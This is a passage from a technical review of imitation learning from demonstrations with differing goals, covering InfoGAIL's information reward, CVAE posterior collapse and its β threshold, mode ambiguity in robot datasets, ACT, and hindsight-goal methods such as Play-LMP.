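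Larger simulated bodies gave similar results. The demonstrations for a two-legged walker mixed running forward, running backward and jumping. Without the reward, every code led to jumping. With it, three codes reproduced the three behaviors about as well as the experts. The demonstrations for a humanoid with 17 degrees of freedom mixed running forward, running backward and balancing. The imitator only balanced without the reward. With it, the imitator learned all three behaviors, although it ran backward less well than the expert.

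These collapses differ from the failure in the corridor, because a walker that only jumps does not reproduce the pooled frequencies and so is a poor solution even by GAIL's own measure. Here the reward seems to have kept training from settling on a bad solution, as well as giving the code a meaning. Hausman and colleagues monitor the recognizer's loss, since a high or rising loss means that the codes are leading to the same behavior. When this happens, they suggest increasing the weight on the reward or adding more noise to the discriminator's inputs.

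The reward also does not favor differences in goal over other differences. When all demonstrations went to a single target, each of two codes produced a different path to it.

### Students trained on likelihood

The claim that nothing rewards separating goals is true of GAIL's discriminator, but not of a model that predicts each action from the whole record. Using the record lowers that model's log loss by 0.59 bits at the corridor junction, so the student needs no code.

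A randomly drawn code is a different matter, and here likelihood training is harsher than GAIL. Suppose a cloning student without memory receives a coin flip with each demonstration and uses it to predict one exit with probability 0.9. The coin has nothing to do with the walker, so the prediction is right half of the time. The average loss is

−½ log₂ 0.9 − ½ log₂ 0.1 ≈ 1.74 bits,

compared with 1 bit for a student that ignores the coin. Training therefore pushes the student to ignore it. Datres and colleagues describe cloning methods whose code represents the ambiguity that the observation leaves open, and a variational method computes such a code from the demonstration itself, so it can carry real information.

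Even an input that does state the goal may earn very little. *Seeing to Act, Prompting to Specify* (2025) analyzes robot policies that receive a camera image V and a written instruction L. The information that the instruction adds about the action can't exceed the doubt that the image leaves about the instruction:

I(A; L | V) ≤ H(L | V).

If every image of a kettle in the training data comes with the instruction to lift the kettle, the right-hand side is zero, and a policy that ignores instructions has the same loss as one that follows them. *LangForce* (2026) gives the same analysis and adds a reward for actions that provide information about the instruction beyond what the image provides. This partly supports Li and colleagues' view, since a student may need a special reward to use goal information that its training data make redundant. But the cause is the redundancy in the data, not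 a general failure of likelihood training to teach a policy to use goals.

Likelihood training can also preserve several modes without a special reward, since it favors the demonstrated proportions, whereas reinforcement learning can destroy them. *UpSkill* (Shah, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that assigns a 70% chance to "yes" being correct and 30% to "no". Rewarding correct answers pushes it toward always choosing "yes". Even imitators trained by cloning don't always keep the proportions. *IMLE Policy* (2025) reports that in a task of pushing a T-shaped block, a diffusion policy, which forms actions by gradually removing noise, leaned toward one mode near the block's edges. A related method, flow matching, produced averaged paths. Preserving both modes also wouldn't by itself provide what the 2017 papers aimed for, a code that a user could set to choose between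 them.

### What later methods changed

Longhini, Emukpere and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Mode Discovery for Fine-tuning Multimodal Generative Policies*, separate learning several modes of behavior from making them selectable. They start with a diffusion policy cloned from mixed demonstrations and leave it unchanged at first. They then train a second policy to choose the diffusion policy's starting noise based on a code, and reward it when the code can be recognized from the states reached. In a simple navigation task, those states carried no information about the code when the cloned policy had learned one goal. They carried about 0.84 of a possible 1 bit when it had learned two goals, and 1.53 of a possible 2 bits when it had learned four. The cloned policy had already learned the modes without this reward, which then made them selectable.

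The information reward also helped preserve modes when reinforcement learning was used to improve the policy. In a lifting task with two modes, the cloned policy used both but succeeded in only 14% of attempts. One standard fine-tuning method raised success to 100% but lost one mode. With the information reward, the policy kept both modes and succeeded in 99% of attempts. In an obstacle task, the cloned policy handled 20 of 24 modes reliably, while the fine-tuned policies kept only 7 to 10 with the information reward and 1 to 6 without it. In a reaching task, no method lost a mode even without the information reward, so the need for it depends on the task and on how unevenly the new reward favors particular modes.

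Shah and colleagues applied the incentive to language models. Their code is a strategy number at the start of the prompt. They don't need a recognizer, because a language model gives the probability of every word it writes. They reward each answer for being more probable under its own strategy number than on average over all the numbers. In an arithmetic game, a small model without this reward solved 79.3% of problems, and giving it five attempts did not improve that result. With the reward, at least one of five attempts succeeded on 89.7% of problems, but a single attempt succeeded on only 39.0%.

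On school mathematics problems, adding the reward to training for correctness increased the five-attempt gain over the original model from 3.8% to 7.0% for a Qwen model and from 2.8% to 3.6% for a Llama model. For a smaller model that already had heavy reasoning training, it turned a 5.2% gain into a 9.8% loss. None of this training involved imitating people with different goals. The experiments show that the reward can create distinct strategies, so its codes may not correspond to demonstrators' goals.

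InfoGAIL's fixed codes have drawn two further criticisms. *Hierarchical Imitation Learning of Team Behavior from Heterogeneous Demonstrations* (2025) points out that a code held constant for a whole task can't represent someone whose intentions change during it. The other concerns the number of codes. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis list this number as the only thing the designer must specify for InfoGAIL, but Mone, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert (2026), in *A Behavior-first approach to Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found that choosing the wrong number hurts the results.

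They tested Ess-InfoGAIL, a 2023 successor that also needs some labeled demonstrations, equal to 1% of the unlabeled set, against their own method. Their method first trains a transformer to place similar trajectories close together, then groups them without a preset number of groups, and only afterwards trains an imitator for each group. The table shows how closely the groups found match the true behaviors, where 1 is a perfect match.

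| Simulated task | True behaviors | Ess-InfoGAIL, 3 codes | 6 codes | 12 codes | Grouping first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 6 | 0.53 | 0.68 | 0.54 | 0.84 |
| Pusher | 6 | 0.74 | 0.90 | 0.62 | 1.00 |
| Walker | 3 | 0.45 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.78 |
| Hopper | 3 | 1.00 | 0.58 | 0.42 | 1.00 |
| HalfCheetah | 3 | 0.76 | 0.62 | 0.35 | 1.00 |

In every task, Ess-InfoGAIL did best with the correct number of codes, and the method that grouped the demonstrations first did at least as well without being given that number. On Pusher and Hopper, even K-means grouped the raw trajectories perfectly when Mone and colleagues gave it the right number of groups. In these cases the imitator did not have to be rewarded for separating the demonstrations, because a separate program had sorted them before imitation began. The transformer that sorted them in the harder cases was still rewarded in training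 for telling trajectories apart.

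## When cloning with a latent code keeps or loses the information

A code computed from the demonstration can help a cloned student, unlike the coin flip in the previous section. Such a code usually comes from a conditional variational autoencoder (CVAE). Whether it separates different kinds of demonstration depends on one weight in the loss and on how ambiguous the demonstrations are.

### Encoder, prior and decoder

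During training, an encoder network reads the observation and the demonstrator's next actions. It outputs a probability distribution over codes, usually a bell curve with its own mean and width for each input. A code z is then drawn from this distribution. The decoder, which is the policy, receives the observation and z and tries to reproduce the recorded actions. When the student acts by itself, the codes come from a separate distribution, the prior. Ren, Veer and Majumdar (2020), in *Generalization Guarantees for Imitation Learning*, use a standard bell curve centered on zero as the prior for every observation. Datres and colleagues also trained versions in which another network predicts the prior from the observation.

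The loss for one demonstration is

reconstruction error + β × KL(encoder's distribution ‖ prior).

The reconstruction error is the distance between the decoder's actions and the recorded ones. The KL term is a penalty that grows as the codes for this demonstration move away from those the prior would supply. Without it, the encoder could give every demonstration its own code in a region the prior almost never reaches. The decoder would then reproduce the training data well but would have had little training on the codes it later receives from the prior. The weight β scales the penalty.

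The designer discards the encoder at deployment because its input includes actions the student has not yet chosen. The student instead samples z from the prior, and the decoder maps the observation and z to actions.

At the corridor junction, the encoder receives the turn that the demonstrator is about to make as input, so it can encode "left" without using the drifts. Once the encoder is removed, a student without memory draws its code at random and takes each exit half of the time, even after three drifts to the left. A CVAE that works perfectly can therefore reproduce both exits without inferring a particular walker's goal.

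The prior could infer the goal if it received the record of earlier steps. It would learn to favor codes for the left exit after three left drifts, because doing so reduces the penalty. At the junction, the penalty for a code that fully identifies the exit is 1 bit under a prior that ignores the record, but only about 0.41 bits under one that makes the best use of it. The difference of 0.59 bits is the value that the argument from prediction assigns to the record. Lynch and colleagues' method for learning from play also pairs an encoder with a learned prior. In the experiments by Datres and colleagues, however, the policies and their priors receive only the current observation.

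A code can cover a short or a long stretch of behavior. Ren and colleagues trained some codes on three steps and others on whole trajectories of up to 50 steps. A code for a few steps might represent turning left to avoid a chair, while a code for a whole trajectory might represent pushing a box at its corner from start to finish. Codes can also represent continuous choices. In one of their tasks, the demonstrator could grasp a mug anywhere along its rim, so different codes produced different grasps even though the grasps did not fall into separate modes.

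### When the code is worth its cost

Suppose that the decoder predicts the probability of each exit and the reconstruction error is its log loss. Without a useful code, the average loss at the junction is 1 bit. If the code carries I bits about the exit, the loss falls to 1 − I, but the penalty is at least I. When the pooled codes match the prior exactly, the total is

(1 − I) + βI = 1 − (1 − β)I.

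The total loss is lowest with a code that carries the full bit if β is below 1, and with a code that carries nothing if β is above 1. When β is 1, the loss is the same either way, so this training objective does not favor separating the two groups.

In posterior collapse, training ends with a code that carries no information about the demonstrated behavior. The posterior is the encoder's distribution, which has become the same for every action. The decoder may also learn to ignore z, and the student behaves as if it had no code.

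Posterior collapse is more harmful when the code is the student's only source of variety, as in the many robot policies whose decoders output a single action for each code. If the code collapses, such a decoder can do no better than the averaging student in the corridor, whereas a decoder that predicts probabilities would still pick an exit.

The threshold for β also depends on how the designer measures error. Suppose the decoder outputs a single number and is trained on squared error, with the exits at −1 and +1. The average error is 1 without a code and 0 with a code that always identifies the exit. Such a code uses at least 0.693 nats (1 bit), so it gives a lower total loss than no code only if β is below 1/0.693 ≈ 1.44. If the recordings instead gave the exits as −0.1 and +0.1, the error without a code would be 0.01 and the threshold would be 0.0144. With β at 0.1, the total loss would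 then be lower without the code, even though the walkers and their goals are the same.

### How much information the modes require

Datres and colleagues prove a lower limit on the information that a code must carry to recover the demonstrated mode. Let M be the mode, K the number of equally likely modes and e the probability that the decoded action belongs to the wrong one. If e is no worse than random guessing, then

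I(A; Z | O) ≥ log₂ K − H(e) − e log₂(K − 1),

where H(e) is the entropy of an event with probability e. The general result replaces log₂ K with the actual entropy of the modes and averages over observations.

With four equal modes, identifying one takes 2 bits. If 10% errors are acceptable, the code can leave some uncertainty. An observer who sees the decoded mode does not know whether it is one of the errors, which is worth H(0.1) = 0.469 bits. In the 10% of cases that are errors, the observer also does not know which of the other three modes was right, which adds 0.1 × log₂ 3 = 0.158 bits. The code must therefore carry at least

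2 − 0.469 − 0.158 ≈ 1.37 bits.

For the corridor's two exits, the same error rate requires at least 1 − 0.469 = 0.531 bits.

The recorded action determines the mode, the encoder computes the code from that action, and the decoder computes a new action from the code. The proof uses the fact that no step can add information about the original mode, so if the decoded action's mode matches the demonstrated one most of the time, the code must have carried enough information to make that possible. Fano's inequality, a standard result about guessing, gives the two corrections for errors.

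The same paper also gives an upper limit, which falls as β rises. Training always has the option of a collapsed solution, whose penalty is zero. Call its total loss C. The best solution can't have a higher loss than this, and its reconstruction error can't be negative, so β times its penalty is at most C. The penalty is never smaller than the information in the code, which gives

I(A; Z | O) ≤ C/β.

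Doubling β halves this ceiling. If the ceiling drops below the information needed to recover the modes, no optimal solution can recover them at the chosen error rate. A low β allows a useful code but does not guarantee that training will find one. The code might also hold information about something other than the mode, such as the exact speed of a movement.

The limits apply equally to goals and routes. In one of the four navigation tasks that Datres and colleagues designed, 16 modes lead from the same start to 16 different endpoints. In another, the 16 modes are different passages to the same endpoint. Both tasks require 4 bits to recover the mode perfectly.

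### Collapse in the navigation tests

On the navigation tasks, where regression never succeeded, the CVAE did well when there were few modes. With a small β, it succeeded in 96% of runs on Circle, which has two modes, and in 94% on Sequential, which has four. To see when the code would collapse, Datres and colleagues trained the CVAE on both tasks with a range of β values. The table shows how much information the code carried about the mode, converted from nats to bits.

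| Task | β | Information about the mode | Wrong mode decoded | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle, 2 modes | 0.001 | 1.00 bits | 0% | 77% |
| Circle, 2 modes | 0.01 | 1.00 bits | 0.1% | 97% |
| Circle, 2 modes | 0.1 | 0.82 bits | 5% | 90% |
| Circle, 2 modes | 0.31 | 0.16 bits | 31% | 17% |
| Circle, 2 modes | 0.62 | 0.00 bits | 50% | 0% |
| Sequential, 4 modes | 0.001 | 2.00 bits | 0% | 92% |
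| Sequential, 4 modes | 0.01 | 1.83 bits | 4% | 94% |
| Sequential, 4 modes | 0.02 | 1.23 bits | 22% | 73% |
| Sequential, 4 modes | 0.04 | 0.00 bits | 75% | 0% |

A plot of the Sequential codes shows four clusters at β = 0.01 and one overlapping cloud at β = 0.1. The table shows that the code had already lost all information about the mode at β = 0.04, where its 75% error rate matches random guessing among four modes.

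The theoretical ceiling is far too generous to predict this. It rules out 90% mode recovery on Sequential only when β exceeds 0.365, about nine times the weight at which the code had already collapsed. A simpler comparison of costs comes much closer. At β = 0.01, the working code gave a reconstruction error of 0.307, compared with 0.347 for a collapsed solution. It saved only 0.040, and its penalty was 1.437 nats. If the solution stayed the same while β increased, it would stop being worthwhile at

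0.040/1.437 ≈ 0.028.

The observed collapse fell between 0.02 and 0.04. On Circle, the same calculation gives 0.25, and the code had lost most of its information by 0.31. Datres and colleagues recommend training once with a low β, calculating this break-even point and then using half of it. They also suggest watching the penalty during training. If it settles below the information required for the desired error rate, the code can't be recovering the modes, even if the total loss looks good.

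Setting β very low can also hurt performance. On Circle, the code identified the mode perfectly at both 0.001 and 0.01, but only 77% of runs succeeded at the lower weight. The encoder probably used codes too far from those the prior supplies at deployment, so the student received unfamiliar codes and acted badly even though it had learned the modes.

### Between the modes

The two tasks with 16 modes were much harder. The generative students, which included CVAEs, diffusion policies and flow policies, succeeded in only 34% to 52% of runs, although their successful runs covered 94% to 100% of the modes. (The paper's main text gives the lower end as 37%, but its full results include 34%.) Coverage is a lenient measure, because a single success counts a mode as covered, and a student with a 47% success rate over 200 runs averages about six successes per mode.

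Datres and colleagues trace much of this failure to smoothness. Diffusion and flow policies turn random noise into actions without an encoder. Suppose a corridor student draws a number u from a standard bell curve and uses it to choose the left exit (−1) or the right exit (+1). It could go left for negative numbers and right for positive ones, but a continuous function can't jump from −1 to +1, so some values of u near zero must produce directions in between, which lead into the wall. If the change takes place between −0.5 and +0.5, about 38% of draws fall in that range. Narrowing the range to between −0.05 and +0.05 reduces this to about 4%, but makes the function ten times as steep.

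The paper proves that this trade-off is unavoidable. A smooth function can't give substantial probability to many well-separated modes, and the probability between modes can shrink only if the function becomes steeper. The same limit applies to a CVAE's decoder. Methods that stabilize training by keeping networks smooth may therefore cause students to lose modes or produce invalid actions between them.

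To measure the trade-off, Datres and colleagues took pairs of noise values that led a flow policy to different modes and tried the values in between. On Circle and Sequential, almost none of these produced invalid paths. On the tasks with 16 modes, roughly half did, and the function was less steep relative to the distance between modes. These measurements fit the theory, but the tasks differ in other ways too, so smoothness may not account for all the failures.

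Some methods apply the penalty to all the codes in a training batch together, which avoids the usual pressure on the code. The left-goers' codes could then fill the negative half of the bell curve and the right-goers' codes the positive half. Together they match the prior exactly, so the penalty is zero even though each code reveals the exit. The 1/β ceiling does not apply to this penalty.

Even when the code keeps the information, it is useful only if the student can draw the right codes at deployment, without the encoder. Across the four navigation tasks, one batch-based method produced valid paths 72% of the time with codes computed from demonstrations, but only 57% with codes from the prior. For the ordinary CVAE, the figures were 65% and 61%. On a block-pushing task with camera images, another batch-based method scored almost zero with a fixed prior, even though it reconstructed the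 demonstrations about as well as the versions that scored higher. Its score rose to 0.44 out of 1 when it learned the prior, and to 0.75 when training also matched codes to the observations in which they occurred.

### A robot that uses one code

*Learning Fine-Grained Bimanual Manipulation with Low-Cost Hardware* (Zhao, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) introduced Action Chunking with Transformers (ACT), a popular robot learning method that shows how a CVAE can work without several modes at deployment. The student predicts a sequence of future actions, or chunk, instead of one action at a time. This reduces the number of decisions at which errors can build up and helps with habits such as pausing, which depend on more than the current observation.

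ACT's encoder compresses the next chunk of actions and the robot's joint positions into what Zhao and colleagues call a style variable, z. The encoder receives no camera images. The decoder combines z with the joint positions and images from four cameras. At deployment, the designers discard the encoder and set z to zero, the center of the prior. The student therefore produces the same chunk whenever it receives the same observation.

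Because of this choice, the deployed student in the corridor would always turn the same way at the junction, even if ACT's code had separated left-goers from right-goers perfectly during training. Zero might also lie on the boundary between the codes for left and right, where the decoder could produce an action between the two. The code may still help in training by accounting for variation that would otherwise pull the decoder toward an average.

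Datres and colleagues give ACT's default β as 10 and argue that this is likely to produce a policy with one mode. Their ceiling supports this, because at β = 10 a code can carry 1 bit only if the collapsed solution's loss is at least 6.93. That loss was 0.46 on Circle and 0.35 on Sequential. The comparison is rough because the right weight depends on the data and on how each method scales its error. They tested weights up to about 5 on the navigation tasks and did not retrain ACT on its own demonstrations.

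ACT worked well on real robots, whatever happened to its code. With about 10 minutes of demonstrations, it succeeded in 80% to 90% of attempts on tasks such as opening a small cup and inserting a battery. These results show that a student can perform delicate tasks while producing only one course of action for each observation. They don't show whether the demonstrations contained several modes that ACT failed to keep.

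### How much ambiguity the datasets contain

A latent code adds no useful information if the observation already determines the action. How much a student could gain by separating modes therefore depends on how ambiguous the action is given the observation. Datres and colleagues estimated this ambiguity in five common simulation datasets and in their tissue-grasping data.

For each of 1,000 sampled states per dataset, the method searched the other demonstrations for similar states and collected the actions that followed. It then fitted a statistical model that allowed for small differences between the states, and counted the modes, or separate peaks, in the resulting distribution of actions, ignoring any with less than 2.5% of the probability. On the navigation tasks, where the true numbers of modes were 2, 4, 16 and 16, it found 2.00, 4.00, 15.97 and 15.92.

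The next table gives the estimates in bits for sequences of 10 and 30 actions, and the performance of policies that predict 10 actions. The last column gives the best result among up to six alternatives to regression, so it somewhat overstates how well a typical alternative performs.

| Dataset | Ambiguity, 10 actions | Ambiguity, 30 actions | Regression | Best other policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
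| LIBERO | 0.007 | 0.017 | 93.6% | 97.1% |
| Meta-World | 0.020 | 0.043 | 57.7% | 73.5% |
| Push-T | 0.038 | 0.004 | 0.72 of 1 | 0.83 of 1 |
| BlockPush | 0.082 | 0.103 | 1.99 of 2 goals | 1.92 of 2 goals |
| Kitchen | 0.083 | 0.147 | 2.76 of 4 goals | 3.21 of 4 goals |
| Tissue grasping | 0.432 | 0.760 | 0% | 95% |

LIBERO and Meta-World contain many manipulation tasks with written instructions. In Push-T, the robot pushes a T-shaped block into position, and in BlockPush, it moves two blocks to two targets. In Kitchen, a robot arm completes several jobs in sequence. The Push-T, BlockPush and Kitchen policies in the table received numerical states instead of images.

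By these estimates, the simulation datasets contain much less ambiguity than an even choice between two actions, which is 1 bit. These are averages, though, so some important decisions could still be ambiguous. Kitchen's 0.147 bits could mean that the next action is nearly certain everywhere, or that about one state in seven offers an even choice and the rest offer none. Datres and colleagues consider the second pattern possible, and it would fit the argument in *MARS Policy* about decision points.

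The tissue data differ by design, with 45 demonstrations of grasping bowel tissue on each side of a sensitive area. Regression aimed between the two sides and grasped the sensitive area in all 20 trials. A flow policy used both sides and succeeded in 19 trials. A CVAE with a learned prior also used both sides and succeeded in 17, as did the policy that had collapsed to one side. With only 20 trials per policy, a difference of two successes is little evidence that one policy is better than another.

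Regression did best on BlockPush, which has more estimated ambiguity than Meta-World, and fell far behind on Meta-World. The table therefore also doesn't show that policies with codes help only when the data are ambiguous. If the estimates are right, most of the better policies' advantage on Meta-World must come from something other than preserving modes. The authors describe regression as competitive in simulation, which is true of several tasks but overstates its performance on Meta-World.

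### Why low ambiguity does not mean few goals

Pan and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by examining trained policies instead of the data. They chose situations that should be ambiguous, such as a point where the robot could push a T-shaped block from either side. Repeated samples from the flow policy formed a single cluster in each situation, and on Push-T they all went to the same side. The policy was therefore not using several modes in those situations, but this result alone doesn't show whether the demonstrations lacked them or the policy had lost them.

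They attribute the missing modes mainly to sparse data. Observations have many dimensions, so a dataset rarely contains two demonstrations that start from nearly the same observation and then diverge. The Kitchen data that Datres and colleagues used, for example, have 566 demonstrations and 30 state variables, which would have more than a billion combinations even if each variable could take only two values. When demonstrators have different goals but never pass through quite the same state, neither a student nor an estimator can detect the ambiguity from the data.

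The size of the neighborhood can affect the measurements. In the Kitchen data, the estimated ambiguity over 30 actions was 0.147 bits, but it fell to zero when Datres and colleagues accepted only closer states as neighbors. A wider neighborhood gave 0.099 bits. The zero may reflect a shortage of comparable demonstrations more than agreement among demonstrators. The estimate for tissue grasping over 30 actions is more trustworthy because it stayed at 0.760 bits with all three neighborhood sizes.

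Sparse data also let a regression student produce varied behavior without a code. Suppose the walkers at the corridor junction stood a few millimeters apart, and those slightly farther forward happened to go left. A flexible student could use this difference to choose the exit. Its output would switch sharply between left and right as the position changed, so it would rarely be the average of the two. New walkers in slightly different positions would then take different exits, but for reasons unrelated to what anyone wanted.

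Pan and colleagues found this kind of behavior in Kitchen, where demonstrators completed the jobs in different orders. Over 1,000 runs per method, regression produced about as varied a set of orders as the flow policy. Its output was slightly more sensitive to small changes in the observation than the flow policy's in Kitchen (14.07 compared with 12.43), and twice as sensitive in Push-T. Datres and colleagues likewise found that their regression student completed BlockPush in varied ways, with 0.98 bits of entropy across its completed sequences. Varied outcomes are therefore weak evidence that a student has separated the demonstrators' goals.

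Pan and colleagues also tried to remove any hidden ambiguity by training new students on recordings of a trained flow policy run without randomness. With the original human data, the flow policy had succeeded 78% of the time and regression 58%. With the new data, flow succeeded 72% of the time and regression 64%. Flow kept an advantage even when the demonstrator always did the same thing in the same state, so multiple modes can't explain all of it. But the gap shrank from 20 points to 8, so hidden modes may explain some of it. The new data may also have been easier to imitate in other ways.

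They attribute the remaining advantage to the fact that flow policies refine an action in several steps and train with noise. They built a two-step policy that always gives the same output for the same observation, and it performed about as well as the flow policy on most tasks. On the ten longest tasks in LIBERO, for instance, it succeeded 82.2% of the time, compared with 81.6% for the flow policy and 78.0% for regression trained on squared error. A method designed to represent several modes can thus improve performance for reasons unrelated to goals.

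### What an instruction leaves unresolved

LIBERO's estimate of 0.007 to 0.017 bits comes from comparing demonstrations only with others that had the same written instruction, so it measures the ambiguity that remains after the student has been told the goal. The result suggests that people carrying out the same instruction from similar states acted much alike. It does not measure how many different actions would be possible without the instruction.

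That second quantity matters for mixed demonstrations, whose goals have no labels. Ten LIBERO tasks differ mainly in their goals. If all ten began from indistinguishable scenes, the instruction could provide up to log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 bits of information about the task. If each scene contained objects that occurred with only one instruction, the instruction might provide none, as with the kettle in the previous section. A student that had learned to ignore the instruction would then fail when someone gave a different one in a familiar scene.

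Researchers could separate these cases by repeating the estimate with demonstrations pooled across instructions. If the ambiguity rose sharply, the instructions would be supplying information that the scene did not. If it stayed near zero, the scene or the robot's position would already reveal what to do. The published LIBERO estimate is compatible with either result, so it can't show whether a student trained without the labels would have to infer the goal.

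We also can't tell from these estimates how much ambiguity large collections of real robot data contain. These collections may pool many operators, buildings and tasks, which should add disagreement about what to do next. But they also contain more varied scenes, which may make near-identical observations rarer or reveal the task through visible objects. Pan and colleagues leave open what role modes play in multi-task data. Datres and colleagues leave the same question open for large real-robot datasets, and they still need a way to estimate modes from images alone. Their current method compares numerical measurements of the robot's state, which may omit the objects that determine the right action. For example, two arms in the same position could be reaching for different cups, and the method might count this as ambiguity even though a camera would show which cup was there.

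## The view that the goal can be read off the outcome

The methods in the previous sections treat the goal as hidden, which it is while the demonstrator is still acting. But a finished recording shows what the demonstrator brought about. Lynch and colleagues use this outcome as the goal, so their student does not have to infer it. They developed the approach for play data, which are continuous recordings of a person pursuing self-chosen, unrecorded goals, without task labels or resets.

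In their account, play is deliberate. The operator looks at the current state s_c, pictures a state s_g that they would like to reach next, and draws a way b of getting there from a repertoire p(b | s_c, s_g), which reflects what they know about the objects. The recording doesn't label s_g, but if the operator succeeds, s_g appears in it as a later state. A hindsight goal is a state that the trajectory reached and that is afterwards used as its goal label.

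Curiosity also leads people to try many things. Lynch and colleagues built a simulated room where a robot arm faces a desk with a sliding door, a drawer, a block and three buttons. Ninety minutes of play by an operator produced 4.2 times as many distinct configurations of these objects as 90 minutes of demonstrations of 18 set tasks. Ninety minutes of random movement produced far fewer than either.

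### Cloning with the last state as the goal

The simpler of their two methods is play-supervised goal-conditioned behavioral cloning, or Play-GCBC. It trains a goal-conditioned policy, which receives the desired outcome as an input. Training repeats four steps:

1. Cut a random window from the recording, about 32 steps or one second long.
2. Take the last state of the window as the goal s_g.
3. At each step, have the policy predict the recorded action from the current state s_t and s_g.
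4. Adjust the policy to reduce the average of −log π(a_t | s_t, s_g) over the window.

The goal is always reachable because the recorded actions led to it. Windows can also start at any frame, so three hours of play at 30 frames per second provide more than 300,000 overlapping examples without labeling.

In the corridor, suppose a window covers a whole walk that ended at the left exit. The student receives "left exit" as an input and can predict the turn at the junction with zero loss, compared with 1 bit for a student that sees only the current cell and 0.41 bits for one that makes the best use of the drifts. The earlier steps can't improve this prediction, so the student has no incentive to infer the goal from behavior. It was given the goal from the end of the same walk, so when it acts by itself, a user has to supply one.

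The incentive can return if the window is too short. Suppose the window covers only the three drifts and ends in the center cell before the junction. All walkers then have the same hindsight goal, whichever exit they wanted. After one left drift, the next drift is also to the left with probability 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, so a student with memory can again predict better by forming a belief about the exit. Play-GCBC has this kind of memory within each window because it uses a recurrent network.

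### A code for how the goal was reached

Knowing the goal doesn't always settle the action. A person can place a ball in a cup or toss it in, and both windows start and end in the same states. Lynch and colleagues therefore developed a second method, Play-LMP (play-supervised latent motor plans), which adds a latent code z for the way the person reached the goal. It is a conditional variational autoencoder whose three parts have new names and inputs:

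- The encoder is the plan recognition network, which reads the whole window.
- The prior is the plan proposal network, which reads only the first and last states.
- The decoder is the policy, which receives the current state, the goal and a code.

The loss for a window of κ steps is

−(1/κ) Σ log π(a_t | s_t, s_g, z) + β × KL(recognition ‖ proposal).

These are the reconstruction error and the weighted penalty from the previous section, with the proposal network as a learned prior. The researchers found that a β below 1 was enough to avoid posterior collapse.

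At test time, a user supplies a goal state, and the student acts on a code drawn from the proposal network. After 32 steps, or about a second, it draws a new code using its current state and the same goal.

In InfoGAIL, the code was the only input that could separate one target from another. In this arrangement, the policy and the proposal network both receive the goal directly. A code that repeated the goal would incur no penalty, because the proposal network could predict it, but it would not help the policy. Only information about how the person got from start to goal can improve the policy's predictions, so the training objective leaves the code to represent the route.

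### Eighteen tasks from unlabeled play

Lynch and colleagues tested the methods on 18 tasks in the playroom, such as opening the drawer, pressing the red button and putting the block on a shelf. For comparison, they collected 100 demonstrations of each task, 1,800 in total, and used behavioral cloning to train a separate policy for each task. To test the play-trained policies on a task, they reset the room to the start of a held-out demonstration and supplied that demonstration's final state as the goal.

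A single Play-LMP policy succeeded in 85.5% of attempts on average, compared with 70.3% for the 18 specialists. With only 30 minutes of play, it still reached 71.8%, although the specialists had 90 minutes of demonstrations. These Play-LMP policies received the exact positions of all objects and trained on at most three hours of play. Play-LMP policies that worked from camera images trained on the largest play dataset, about seven hours, and also did better than the specialists.

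The specialists differed from Play-LMP in both data and method, so this comparison doesn't show what the latent plan contributed. Play-GCBC is a better comparison because it used the same play data and hindsight goals but no latent plan. Play-LMP did better than Play-GCBC on average, with a gain of up to 50 percentage points on one task. But when the arm's starting position shifted by up to 0.4 meters, both play-trained policies were more robust than the specialists, probably because the play data was varied.

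The play-trained students also tried again after failing. In one run, Play-LMP needed three attempts to close the sliding door. In another, it knocked over the block it was supposed to lift, then picked it up from its new position. We would expect such recoveries from a student that can pursue a goal when circumstances change, but these are selected examples, and the students were given the goal as an input throughout. The operator had also dropped and retrieved objects during play, so the recordings contained similar recoveries.

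To see what the codes represented, the researchers passed 512 random play windows and a set of task demonstrations through the recognition network and plotted the codes in two dimensions. Some regions contained mostly drawer movements and others mostly button presses, although the network was trained without task labels. The plot is suggestive, but the researchers didn't measure how well the groups separated. The network also takes the whole window as input, so the codes could differ only because the arm was in different places.

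### When the outcome was not what the person wanted

When a person reaches for a cup and accidentally knocks it over, the window that ends there gets "cup on its side" as its goal. This label is wrong about what the person wanted, but it correctly describes what the actions achieved, so a student can still learn from it how to knock over a cup.

In the corridor, such accidents make the student a poorer model of what people want, but no less likely to reach the exit it is given. If one walker in ten takes the wrong exit by mistake, regardless of how they drifted earlier, the hindsight goal is wrong about the intention in 10% of walks. Walkers who left by the left exit then drifted left with probability 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74, instead of 0.8. A student told to reach the left exit would therefore drift left slightly less often, but it would still turn left at the junction every time.

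Outcomes that depend on luck are a bigger problem. Suppose people place the ball in the cup half the time and toss it the other half, and that placing always works but only one toss in five does. Among the windows that end with the ball in the cup, one in six is a toss. A student given "ball in the cup" as its goal would toss the ball in one attempt out of six and succeed 87% of the time, although it could have succeeded every time by placing the ball. The student could have learned from the missed tosses that tossing is unreliable, but hindsight labeling turns them into successful demonstrations of "ball on the table".

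Imitating relabeled trajectories, generally called goal-conditioned supervised learning, has this weakness even when the original goal is known. *Autonomous Learning From Success and Failure* (2025) criticizes it for ignoring the mismatch between the original goal and the state reached, and proposes also learning from that mismatch. This method can't be applied directly to play data, because nobody recorded the original goals.

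Hindsight goals can be useful even if the behavior was never aimed at them. In *Learning to Play by Imitating Humans*, Dinyari, Sermanet and Lynch (2020) trained a policy to imitate 32 minutes of human play without giving it a goal. They let this policy act in the playroom for 10 hours, with no person choosing goals for it, then trained Play-LMP on both the human play and the policy's play, using hindsight goals for both. Success on the 18 tasks rose from 65.6% with human play alone to 74.6%.

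The behavior still has to be purposeful enough to produce interesting outcomes. When Dinyari and colleagues added random movements instead, success fell, even though hindsight labels describe the results of random movements just as accurately. Cloned play from a smaller network also reduced success, to 54.2%. Human intentions seem to matter here mainly because they lead to varied and skillful contact with objects. It matters less whether each label matches an intention, at least for an imitator trained to reach states that a user specifies.

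### Windows built around contact

Belkhale and Sadigh (2022), in *PLATO*, argue that wrong goals do harm the student, because they hide the reason for its actions. Their examples involve ordinary windows more than accidents. In their setting, a goal describes only the objects, since a user can't be expected to know the robot's final pose. Suppose a window shows the robot reaching toward a block but ends before it makes contact. The block hasn't moved, so the goal is the same as the block's starting state and gives the student no information about the reach. A longer window might begin with a push and end during a lift, so the goal for the pushing actions would be a lifted block.

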